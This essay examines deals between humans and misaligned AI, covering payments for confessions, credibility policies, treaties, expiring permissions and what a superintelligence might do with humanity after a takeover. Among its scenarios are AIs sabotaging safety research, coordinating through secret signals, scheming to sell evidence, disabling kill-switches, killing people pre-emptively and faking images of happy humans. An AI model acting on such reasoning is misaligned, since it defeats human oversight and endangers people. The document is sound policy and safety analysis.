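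### What a deal with an AI would contain

Redwood Research proposes a deal in which an AI company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could ask the trustees to give the money to a cause, invest it, or buy computing time for the AI to think about its values. In return, the AI would reveal ways it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report any security holes it knew about. It would also disclose the secret signals its copies use to cooperate.

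An AI may not remember a negotiation once the conversation ends, so the company would train it on documents about the deal. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for inspecting AI systems. They could then use stored records to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

In a deal with an AI, what humans should ask for depends on what they can verify. Evidence of misalignment is the easiest to verify, because people can immediately check a hidden flaw that an AI points out in its earlier work. Difficult research may take them years to judge. A promise not to attempt a takeover is even harder to verify, since an AI that hasn't attacked may be keeping its word or waiting to attack.

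Paying for confessions could also backfire. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a hypothetical company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Peter Salib, the law professor who, with Simon Goldstein, proposed contract rights for AI, points out that confessing could leave the AI worse off, because its developers might respond by modifying it or never releasing it.

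Humans would not always want a deal either. If the early AI's goals were abhorrent, giving it a share of the future could be worse than accepting some risk of a takeover by a later AI with more tolerable goals.

The AI would have a reason to keep its side of the deal even when nobody was checking, because its payment would depend on humans staying in control. For the same reason, the deal would give humans nothing after a takeover by some other AI, which could take the foundation's money.

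### How much would humans have to offer?

Suppose an AI that tries to take over has a 20% chance of getting everything and an 80% chance of getting nothing. Humans offer it a guaranteed share of all resources if it doesn't try.

If the AI values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, an attempt is worth 20% of everything to it, so it should accept any guaranteed share above 20%.

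A risk-averse AI values each extra unit less than the one before. Suppose it values a share *s* at √*s*. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2, and the AI should accept if:

√*s* > 0.2, so *s* > 4%

Now suppose the AI thinks humans will pay only with probability *q*. The linear AI needs *qs* > 0.2, and the risk-averse one needs *q*√*s* > 0.2. Their smallest acceptable shares are:

| Chance that humans will pay, in the AI's view | Linear AI | Risk-averse AI |
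|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 40% | 16% |
| 25% | 80% | 64% |
| 20% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Distrust can make a deal impossible well before the last row, because there is also a limit to what humans would give up. If they are risk-averse in the same way as the risk-averse AI, their 80% chance of keeping everything is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 64%, so they would give up at most 36%. The linear AI would ask for more than that if its trust fell below about 56%, and the risk-averse AI would if its trust fell below about 33%.

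Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be much more cautious. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

The AI's utility never rises above 1, however rich it gets, so controlling the universe is worth hardly more to it than $1,000. If it had a 20% chance of taking over and fully trusted humans to pay, it would accept about $22 not to try. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that humans would pay, it would want about $51. An AI 10,000 times less cautious would want 10,000 times as much, which a rich company could still afford.

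Making the AI even more cautious would cause a different problem. It might prefer stealing $10 with almost no risk of failure to a 51% chance of being paid $394.

However cautious the AI is, it would accept a deal only if it thought humans were more likely to pay than it was to win. An AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would have to be even surer of being paid. Forethought's researchers accept this, and hope to make deals with weaker systems that could help align the stronger ones. They also have to assume that the training works. An AI might learn to be cautious about money and still want as many paperclips as possible. The researchers think this is unlikely, because an AI that understood how to turn money into paperclips would be acting against its own goals, but they call this a conjecture.

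### Why would either side believe the other?

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and already test AI systems on invented scenarios, so an AI that received a generous offer could reasonably suspect another test. Even if the offer were real, no law would stop people from taking the money back. An AI company also has no authority to promise a share of the future on behalf of humanity, or of a government that might strongly disapprove of the negotiation.

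Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests how a company could make some of its statements believable to AI systems. The company would reserve a pair of tags for text it guaranteed to be true, and let only a few administrators use them. Software would remove the tags from anything outside users sent. The company would train its models to recognise the tags, publish a quarterly report on whether it had kept to the policy, and store the models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later. Even outside the tags, it would not make false offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy.

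The policy is a draft for a hypothetical company, and its exceptions show how hard the problem is. For example, if a company couldn't keep outsiders from using the tags, it might need to test a model on lies placed between the tags. An AI would also learn about the policy from text its developers had selected.

*A taxonomy of barriers* gives more reason for hope about this. An AI that does AI research needs accurate beliefs about the field, including how well developers can implant false memories and beliefs. It could therefore judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would be harder than honoring it. It could also ignore the possibility that everything it knows is false, because in that case nothing it did would help. This works only if some evidence remains hard to fake, so the paper suggests that developers consider halting some research on implanting beliefs. The drawback is that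 the same techniques help researchers test whether a model is dangerous.

Small, immediate payments avoid many of these difficulties. If an AI can spend the money at once on something nobody can undo, it doesn't have to trust future governments. A company that made many such payments would also build a record of keeping its word.

Humans also have reasons to doubt an AI's promises. Current models can behave as if they had different goals in different conversations, so a promise made in one may not affect what the model does in another. According to the taxonomy, people could still buy evidence from such a system, because they can check the evidence regardless of what the system does later.

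Developers have made and kept at least one promise of this kind. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish. The experiment sets a useful precedent for honesty, but it is weak evidence that paying models makes them cooperate, and the model had no realistic chance of taking over.

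### The case for a negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks an AI with different goals from ours would probably prefer a negotiated settlement to a war. Fighting uses up resources, so there is usually an agreement that would leave both sides better off.

The political scientist James Fearon identified three reasons why rational enemies might fight. They may hide how strong they are, want something they can't divide, or be unable to commit to an agreement. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. Redwood Research agrees that indivisible goods are rare, but treats commitment as the main obstacle to a deal.

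If the AI is growing stronger, commitment becomes harder over time. An AI might sincerely agree to a settlement when a war would destroy a tenth of what it wants, but ten years later a war might destroy almost none of it. Humans could try to keep some way of punishing the AI, such as a device that would wreck its data centres if they stopped sending a signal. But the device would have to keep working as the AI spread out and learned more about how to disable it.

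A settlement could also be rational for the AI and terrible for people. People can't demand more than the AI would lose in a war, and a share that sounds adequate in the long run could be far too small at the start. If humans kept 0.01% of the world's land, 8 billion people would have about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Montenegro. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, they would need roughly 4% of all land, not counting farms. An AI in a hurry would also want those resources most in the early years, for its own expansion.

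Barnett's argument is therefore better evidence that some settlement would exist than that people would like it. How much people got from the settlement would depend on what they could still threaten or offer when they signed it.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Rival governments could also make agreements with each other before any of them had a decisive lead. No court can enforce agreements between great powers, so Forethought's essay on early agreements examines how AI might help governments keep their word.

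| Arrangement | What would hold it together | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides grow at an agreed pace | Each monitors the other and punishes small breaches | One side secretly builds something decisive |
| Each side binds itself | Its own AI systems retaliate automatically, or damage its own assets if it cheats | The rival can't verify what those systems would do |
| A joint enforcer | An AI-controlled force stronger than a cheat could resist | Somebody corrupts the AI, or its designers fail to align it |
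| Gradual merging | Each side comes to depend on institutions they share | One side learns to do without them |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for the first arrangement. It limited missile defences so that both sides would remain vulnerable and have less reason to attack. The author is fairly unsure whether any of this would work for a treaty that divided the future, but is more hopeful than not.

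An AI that obeyed its government could be a problem too. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI systems which do what their users want would by default have incentives to break the law. This would make it harder for states to believe each other's promises about what they would do once they had AGI.

These treaties could reduce the risk of a takeover if they removed the pressure to race, but they would be dangerous if alignment failed. A misaligned joint enforcer would already have the strongest army in the world, and systems that let a state damage its own assets would help any AI trying to disarm that state. The treaties' promises to humans would then last only as long as the enforcer chose to keep them.

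### Permissions that run out

AGI could make a bad decision permanent, so MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. They could expire after 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, which would happen sooner if the systems were thinking faster. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Countries started negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Making the first terms temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

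When power is shifting, an expiry date lets whoever has become stronger by then demand better terms, and both sides may race to be that party. If the stronger party is an AI, it matters what happens when nobody renews. A permit for an AI to run the electricity grid should lapse, so that control returns to people. A law against AI systems secretly copying themselves should stay in force, because otherwise an AI could end it just by delaying the vote.

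Some grants of power would be hard to withdraw even with an expiry date. MacAskill notes that if digital minds could vote, their numbers would soon give them almost all the votes. They could then block any attempt to take the vote away. He thinks decisions about AI rights are good candidates for temporary laws, since nobody yet knows which decisions are right.

Refusing such grants keeps humans in charge only as long as they can still do the work themselves. After 20 years of AI running the grid, there might be no engineers left who could take it back, and the government would have little choice but to renew the AI's control. A government that wanted to keep the choice open would have to keep training engineers and regularly let them run the grid, despite the delays and expense. Rivals that handed over everything would pull ahead, so this measure also depends on some agreement between them.

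### Who gets the stars?

Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and distance and strong defences might make early claims to them hard to overturn. MacAskill thinks the default is likely to be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to arrive keeps what it takes.

One remedy would be a treaty that bans large claims in space until countries agree on how to divide them, or one that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also suggests including a clause in other new laws to make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects such travel soon.

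Another option is to divide the resources in advance. Each person could receive a tradeable claim on some number of stars, but many might sell too early. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. Forethought's essay on early agreements suggests limiting how much of a future claim anyone can trade away, perhaps to 10%.

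These rules could stop one country from using the solar system's resources to dominate the rest. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even a short head start could be decisive. But an AI that had taken over would control all the spacecraft that mattered, and humans could not enforce their certificates for distant stars against it. The rules might still guide an AI that wanted to know what humans had considered fair.

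### Slowing development

Slower development would let humans keep their existing leverage for longer, though it wouldn't add to it. They would have more time to test AI systems, negotiate and notice mistakes.

Each country has a reason to speed up if others slow down. MacAskill thinks cooperation is still possible because political leaders have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and in which they might lose power. If each side can see what the other is doing, it can also respond to a breach before the other gains a decisive advantage. Power stations and chip factories take time to build and are hard to hide, so countries could agree to limit how many they build each year. Software improvements are much harder to limit, and might by themselves make AI vastly more capable.

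A country with a large lead could slow down alone. The United States might persuade China to accept its lead by promising to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. MacAskill argues that this promise would be in America's interest, because 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. But the leader could become the sole ruler, so he wants power divided within the leading country or coalition.

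Companies have also made voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments to the White House, including to test their systems for safety before releasing them, and eight more joined that September. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below thresholds set in advance.

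These commitments could help people notice a dangerous AI sooner. They bind companies only through their own interests and reputations, and they don't bind an AI.

### What would hold a superintelligence to a promise?

Every measure so far relies on somebody who can punish a breach or somebody who wants to keep the agreement. After a takeover, humans could no longer punish a breach, so a superintelligence would keep an old promise only if its values or its rivals gave it a reason to.

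Suppose that in 2030 people agree not to shut down an AI, and in return it promises to leave them the Earth if it ever gains power. If it took over in 2040, it would already have everything it wanted from the deal and would gain nothing by keeping its promise. People in 2030 would therefore have to judge whether it was the kind of AI that keeps its word, using tools that may already have failed to show that it was misaligned.

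If several AI systems shared power and each refused to deal with known promise-breakers, an AI could have a reason to keep its promises to humans, because breaking them would lose it future trade with the others. But the other AIs might not take a broken promise to humans as a sign that it would cheat them too, for the same reason that they might not be alarmed when it took human property. If one AI ruled alone, there would be no other AIs to refuse to trade with it.

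That leaves the AI's values, which humans can influence only while they control its training. MacAskill argues that value alignment is worth pursuing partly because it could improve the outcome even if AI disempowers humanity. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing society of their own on Earth, and use only resources outside the solar system. He would rather give AI a good way of thinking about ethics than a fixed list of values, because an AI might correct a slightly mistaken way of thinking but would tend to preserve slightly mistaken values. He doubts companies will do this, since they want models that make predictable judgements and avoid controversy.

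A takeover would suggest that this training had failed, but perhaps only in part. An AI could care too little about its instructions to obey them but still care enough about honesty to keep a promise that took few of its resources. Developers who wanted an AI to keep such a promise after a takeover would have to train for honesty separately from obedience, and test whether a model keeps its word when it would gain from breaking it and nobody could object.

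## Could being preserved lead to something better?

An AI that kept a promise to leave people the Earth would still hold nearly everything else. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* is an essay on why even a misaligned superintelligence might spare its creators. The essay accepts that such an arrangement would be a bad outcome by most human values, but suggests it could be "a stepping stone to something better" if people could still influence what came next.

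The essay doesn't develop this hope into an argument. A full version would need four premises:

1. Humans survive in a state in which they can act.
2. The order isn't completely settled, or its rulers' values leave room for change.
3. At least one route leads from survival to a larger share of resources or power.
4. The chance of taking that route isn't outweighed by the worse fates that survival also makes possible.

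Each premise rests on argument, and the figures below are mostly illustrations.

### What a small chance is worth

Suppose an AI leaves humans a reserve with a billionth of all resources, and they have a 1% chance of later gaining a tenth. Their expected later share is:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is a million times the reserve. If value is proportional to resources, nearly all the value of preserving humanity comes from the 1% chance. Even a chance of 1 in 100 million would be worth as much as the reserve.

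But value might level off. Each tenfold increase in resources might add the same amount of value, or value might have a ceiling that a small reserve already gets close to. In the last row of this table, a share *s* has a value of *s*/(*s* + 10⁻¹⁰), which can never exceed 1.

| How value grows | Value of the reserve | Value of a tenth | Part of the total that comes from the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
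| In line with resources | 0.000000001 | 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| One unit for each tenfold increase above a trillionth | 3 | 11 | About 2.6% |
| Towards a ceiling of 1 | 0.91 | Almost 1 | About 0.1% |

In the last two rows, preservation matters mainly because of the lives people would lead in the reserve.

A billionth is also a generous reserve, equal to four galaxies, or about 50 stars for everyone alive today. Greenblatt's figure of under a billionth was for what an AI would give up by delaying its expansion, and the people it spared might get only one planet. The 1% chance would then be an even larger part of the total in the first row.

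*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes several ethical views that would lead people to different rows. On "equivalence views", which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Someone with this view has a strong reason to want an AI to spare people, but wouldn't count it as a further loss if human descendants never lived in distant galaxies. On "further-loss views", extinction is also bad because of everything that would then never exist. A utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible might count at least 10⁵⁸ happy people as part of that loss.

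Anyone who values resources as in the first row would have to keep humanity going through almost any amount of misery for a small chance of a tenth of the universe. Suppose life in the reserve were so miserable that it was ten times as bad as a good life there would be good. The reserve would then be worth −0.00000001, and the 1% chance would still outweigh it 100,000 times over. This seems a good reason not to rely on the first row alone.

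### Able to act, in an order that can change

Nesov describes a case between living on an intact Earth, where people could act, and being kept only as data, where they couldn't. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he suggests that a superintelligence would make humanity harmless, perhaps by giving it no direct access to the physical world. In his scenario, the AI wouldn't tamper with anyone's mind, so people could think whatever they liked and even plan a rebellion, but they couldn't carry it out. They could still ask the AI for more, but they couldn't take or build anything in the physical world themselves.

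Earlier arguments suggest that an AI could make its order last for a very long time, though nobody knows whether it would succeed. If it failed, humans could end up worse off as easily as better off, because a small shift in how much the AI valued them could lead to either extinction or shared power. If each outcome had a 1% chance of happening in any century, humans would have only an even chance of gaining a share of power before they died out.

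People who agree about the facts could want opposite things. If the reserve already provides most of what matters, an order that treats humans well and can never change is better than one that might. If nearly all the value lies in getting a larger share, humanity should prefer an order that can change and accept the risk that it changes for the worse.

### Who would open each route?

There are several ways survivors might end up with more than the AI first left them. In nearly all of these cases, somebody else makes the important decision.

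| Route | Who decides | What humans contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The AI revises its values | The AI | Its early training, and perhaps their example |
| AIs divide and one side favours humans | The rival AIs | Some support, if they have any to give |
| Another civilisation appears | That civilisation and the AI | Evidence of how the AI treats weaker beings |
| Humans enhance themselves or settle elsewhere | The AI, by allowing it | Their own work and development |
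| Somebody restores stored people | Whoever holds the data | The records they left |

### If the AI changed its mind

One reason for hope comes from a Forethought essay on deliberately handing control to AI, which argues that if no values are objectively correct, AI systems that reflect on philosophy will produce an upgraded version of human values. But this argument is about a handover that people choose, presumably to AI systems whose values start out close to human ones. An AI that took over because it wanted something else might produce an upgraded version of its own values instead.

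Reflection could also remove whatever concern the AI had for humans. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that an AI would keep an odd wish to kill people if it had picked one up in training. He thinks that on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the humans who happen to be alive. This is reassuring if the AI starts out hostile, but the same reasoning applies if it starts out fond of people. It might decide that it really valued good conversation, and could get far more of it from minds it designed itself.

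Humans could contribute most to this route before the takeover, by training the AI to keep thinking about what is good. Afterwards, they could tell it little that it didn't already know. Living people would still make choices, though, and an AI that was unsure what respecting them involved, and wanted to know, could ask them.

### If AIs divided

Humans might need only one friendly AI among many. If ten AIs held equal shares and one gave humans a hundredth of its share, humans would have a thousandth of everything, which is a million times the reserve in the example.

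The friendly AI would have to compete successfully with nine that gave nothing away. A commenter on Nesov's essay asks why intelligent beings should always want more, when many human traditions teach balance and detachment. Another answers that AIs that didn't want more would lose out to those that did. A third points out that the heads of the largest companies tend to be less ruthless than drug dealers or warlords, so ruthlessness doesn't always win. The reply is that states and laws restrain company heads. Humans would therefore have much better prospects if the AIs formed a "decent society", but humans would have little part in forming it.

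Divisions between AIs would also be dangerous for people. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* mentions that an AI might kill humans early in case they later sided with a rival civilisation, and a rival AI on Earth would give it the same reason. If people were useful enough for one AI to want their help, its rival would have a reason to get rid of them.

### If another civilisation appeared

Robin Hanson and his colleagues propose that advanced civilisations expand very fast but are rare and young, so the light from their expansion hasn't reached us yet. In their "grabby aliens" model, humanity is probably early, and other civilisations may appear within hundreds of millions of years. An AI that expected to meet them might treat its makers well to look trustworthy.

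This incentive could also lead an AI to give humans a larger share, not just survival. An AI that only kept humans alive would give up so little that strangers might learn nothing from it, just as you learn little about a billionaire's character from a small donation. The AI would have to be much more generous to convince them.

How strongly this would move an AI depends on its decision theory:

- Under causal decision theory, it would spare people only if it expected this to bring about some benefit, such as avoiding retaliation. Once they stopped being useful, it would have no further reason to keep them.
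- Under evidential decision theory, it would choose the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Sparing people might be evidence that it is the kind of agent that gets on with others. But killing them might be evidence that it is ruthless and efficient, and so likely to survive.
- Under functional decision theory, it would choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons in the same way. It would have the strongest reason to spare people if it wanted to live among AIs that cooperate.

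Strangers would also have to check what they saw. In the essay, a friend of the author worries that the AI might have "nerve-stapled" people "to smile for the cameras". If faking happy humans took fewer resources than keeping them happy, the AI could kill everyone and send fake pictures. Strangers who expected this wouldn't bother to ask for evidence, and the incentive would disappear. The essay offers no strong answer, only the thought that an honest AI would want to welcome inspectors.

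Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds directly. A visitor could then judge the AI without looking at how it treats humans, and if the AI saw that the visitor didn't care about its own makers, it would have less reason to impress the visitor. The author replies that an AI would be unwise to open its mind to a visitor that might be more powerful, and that a clever visitor could fake an honest mind. These problems prolong the uncertainty between the AIs, but they don't show that treating humans well would resolve it.

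Even visitors who cared about humans might not give them any power. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of its exported livestock in Indonesian abattoirs. Such objections may improve how the animals are treated without giving them any power.

### If humans could grow, or come back

People in a reserve might use their resources to become more capable, but Nesov thinks there are absolute limits on how far they could go. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, and only so much matter fits around one star. A mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals between its parts. So people confined to a small reserve could become far more intelligent than anyone today and still never match the strongest AIs.

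They would therefore need somewhere else to go, but the AI would have claimed the galaxies still within reach while humans waited. The delay alone wouldn't be a serious problem. If the expansion of the universe carries one galaxy out of reach every three years, humans who waited a million years would lose about 333,000, or less than 0.01% of the total.

The AI might also object to their success, since it would have a reason to stop people who were becoming harder to manage. If it were so far ahead that nothing they did could threaten it, it could safely let them grow, but it would still gain nothing by giving them more stars.

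Restoring people from stored data also raises the question of whether anyone would really come back. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay thinks frozen brains might keep enough information for a superintelligence to work out the mind from the positions of the molecules, without anyone having to thaw and revive the brain. Even the smallest relevant parts of a brain, such as the connections between its cells, contain many atoms, so much could decay before all trace of them was gone. Such a reconstruction still wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants their own first-person experience to continue.

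The freezers would also need upkeep. Their tanks lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so staff must top them up every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks. After a takeover, the tanks would be topped up only if the AI did it or let people do it.

Even people who were perfectly restored would live only in whatever reserve the AI allowed. They would do better if their stored data passed to a kinder successor or to generous aliens. The data needs no food or living space, so it might outlast an AI that would never have tolerated a living population.

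### Why disempowerment might be permanent

Nesov gives humanity about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment and a 20% chance of extinction. He expects most of the remaining futures to end in permanent disempowerment. The 2% includes futures in which no takeover happens. Even if it consisted entirely of futures in which humanity lost control and later recovered, those would be only one in 40 of the futures in which humanity survives.

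He singles out disempowerment because it is the one harm that would take a superintelligence substantial resources to fix. Curing every disease in the reserve would take knowledge, which the AI has, and a little matter that it has already set aside. Giving people a larger share would mean handing over more matter, the one thing that even a superintelligence can run short of. An AI could therefore treat people extremely well for a million years without ever enlarging their reserve, so its kindness would be poor evidence that it would eventually share power.

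Nesov's pessimism depends on the AI always having another use for matter, so the argument is weaker if the AI has limited goals. Once it had achieved them, it might give humans a galaxy as readily as a cure for a disease.

Talk of survival can hide the size of this loss. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive that leaves a future worth roughly nothing. Someone could describe the same future by saying "humanity will probably survive," which may also be accurate but sounds like good news.

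MacAskill also warns that a pleasant future can fall far short of what is possible. He imagines a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people want now. It might be only slightly better than the present compared with the best futures humanity could reach. In one of his examples, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving future is only 10% as good as it could be:

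- Removing all risk to survival adds 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 80% × 90% = 72%.

A comfortable reserve for humans under AI rule could look a lot like the common-sense utopia, and the people in it might not feel that anything was missing. The example isn't about such people, though, and MacAskill wouldn't count them as having survived.

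### When survival is worse than extinction

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that preserved humans might live at bare subsistence, with no political power and restricted technology, while the AI expands through space. People who give most weight to suffering might prefer a quick end for humanity over a long future of this kind.

Nesov considers such misery unlikely because a good life in the reserve would be easy to provide. He puts about a 1% chance on futures that, apart from limiting people's resources, seriously conflict with what they would want. But his reasoning assumes the AI cares how people live. An AI that kept humans only to show or sell to somebody else would have no reason to make them happy unless the other party checked.

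Greenblatt suggests that somebody could threaten to hurt humans to get something from a party that cared about them, and might pay the AI to carry out the threat. The result would probably be worse than death. This counts against the hope that kind strangers will improve people's position, because anyone willing to pay for human welfare can also be blackmailed over it.

How much these risks matter depends on how you weigh suffering against happiness. MacAskill's draft estimate is that suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as happiness. At that weighting, if humans have a 1% chance of flourishing across a tenth of the universe, a 0.1% to 0.25% chance of equally widespread misery would cancel out the whole benefit.

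Misery confined to the reserve would hardly affect that calculation, but it would matter to someone who values preservation mainly for the lives in the reserve. With a weight of ten on misery, a 1% chance of it there would reduce the reserve's value by about a tenth.

A small power, the right to refuse to go on, could make the worst cases less bad. If an AI let people decide whether to have children, or refuse to be restored from data, they wouldn't have to prolong a bad future indefinitely. In the worst cases, people might value this right more than another galaxy. Greenblatt doesn't count an informed human decision to stop existing as extinction by AI. However, the AI could still take this choice away, and it could restart uploads that had asked it to stop.

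### Hope before a takeover

Believing that an AI would probably spare humanity could make people less careful about preventing a takeover. Neither essay that treats survival as plausible recommends being less careful. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* says people shouldn't rely on being spared, and Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll probably shouldn't affect what anyone does.

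The arithmetic supports them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, and humans would have half of all resources if they kept control. After a takeover, they would have the reserve from the example and its 1% chance of a tenth. If value grows in line with resources, the hope of recovery adds:

0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002

If complacency raised the risk of a takeover from 20% to 21%, the loss would be about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 25 times the value of the hope that being preserved could lead to something better.

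Nesov thinks people are already too impatient. Building superintelligence might get humanity its small share within ten years, but waiting 1,000 years would give people time to build it safely and perhaps keep far more. Humanity would lose about one galaxy every three years by waiting, or about 330 out of 4 billion. He recognises that people alive now might want AI sooner to extend their lives, but suggests they could have themselves frozen instead.

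Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to prefer a settlement to a war, disagrees about the delay. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that a delay would deny existing people very large benefits. He thinks a long pause is clearly worthwhile only if you value the human species beyond the people in it. That seems too strong, since someone who cares only about people alive today could also want a delay if it greatly reduced their chance of being killed.

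### What else would fill the universe?

The calculations so far give no value to anything outside the reserve. MacAskill questions this assumption in his essay on path-dependence for Forethought. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. To think that a takeover is bad in the long run, you therefore have to think that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

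He makes a similar point about other kinds of extinction. If humans died out but most mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If all life on Earth died, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Either replacement might take hundreds of millions of years to appear, while an AI that had taken over would already be here.

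Let *c* be the value of what an AI does with a given amount of resources, compared with what humans would do with it. If value grows in line with resources, moving a tenth of the universe from the AI to humans adds:

0.1 × (1 − *c*)

The gain is the full tenth if the AI's civilisation is worthless (*c* = 0) and zero if it is as good as a human one (*c* = 1).

Yudkowsky and Soares expect *c* to be close to 0. In *Losing the Future*, they imagine every star within ten thousand light years enclosed in energy collectors, with nobody there who is happy about it. They argue that a feature of minds will be common in the distant future mainly if something wants it to be. Deep Blue played chess well without feeling pleasure or pain, and they guess that a superintelligence could do whatever it wanted without being conscious. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly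 below 50%, and the chance that it would care about *happy* consciousness lower still. Even if it did care about happy consciousness, it might fill galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, which they would consider a tragedy compared with full and varied lives.

Barnett thinks *c* could be around 1, at least for utilitarians. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm. If so, it may arise in many kinds of complex mind, including AI systems. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys getting a luxury watch.

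He adds that humans wouldn't be trying to fill the universe with happy beings either. He expects people who kept control to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, and thinks many would rather preserve wild nature than build computers for billions of digital minds. He also doubts that AI systems' goals would be as alien as making as many paperclips as possible, because systems trained on human writing would share many human ideas about what is valuable.

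Paul Christiano is less comfortable with this sort of sympathy. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano says it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Barnett replies that such a system could still be conscious and get satisfaction from its work. This is a fair reply to the claim that strange goals make a civilisation worthless, but it doesn't show that the system would have experiences, or that they would be good.

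The AI's character matters too. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues that future AI systems will plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because people fall so far short of those standards. But it recognises that a takeover is evidence that the AI's values are much worse than usual. The same is true of a person who seizes the world, but AI values are far more uncertain, so the worst of them might be worse than any human's.

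Some definitions of humanity obscure the comparison. Torres notes that Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence that had killed every human being. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Two people could therefore agree that humanity must survive when one of them means only the AI.

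The value of *c* also affects what the people in the reserve should ask for. If they persuaded the AI to improve its own civilisation enough to raise *c* by 0.01, the gain across the whole universe would be about 0.01. That is ten times the value of their 1% chance of getting a tenth of the universe, even if the AI's civilisation would otherwise be worthless. The AI might also agree to this more readily, because it could keep all its galaxies.
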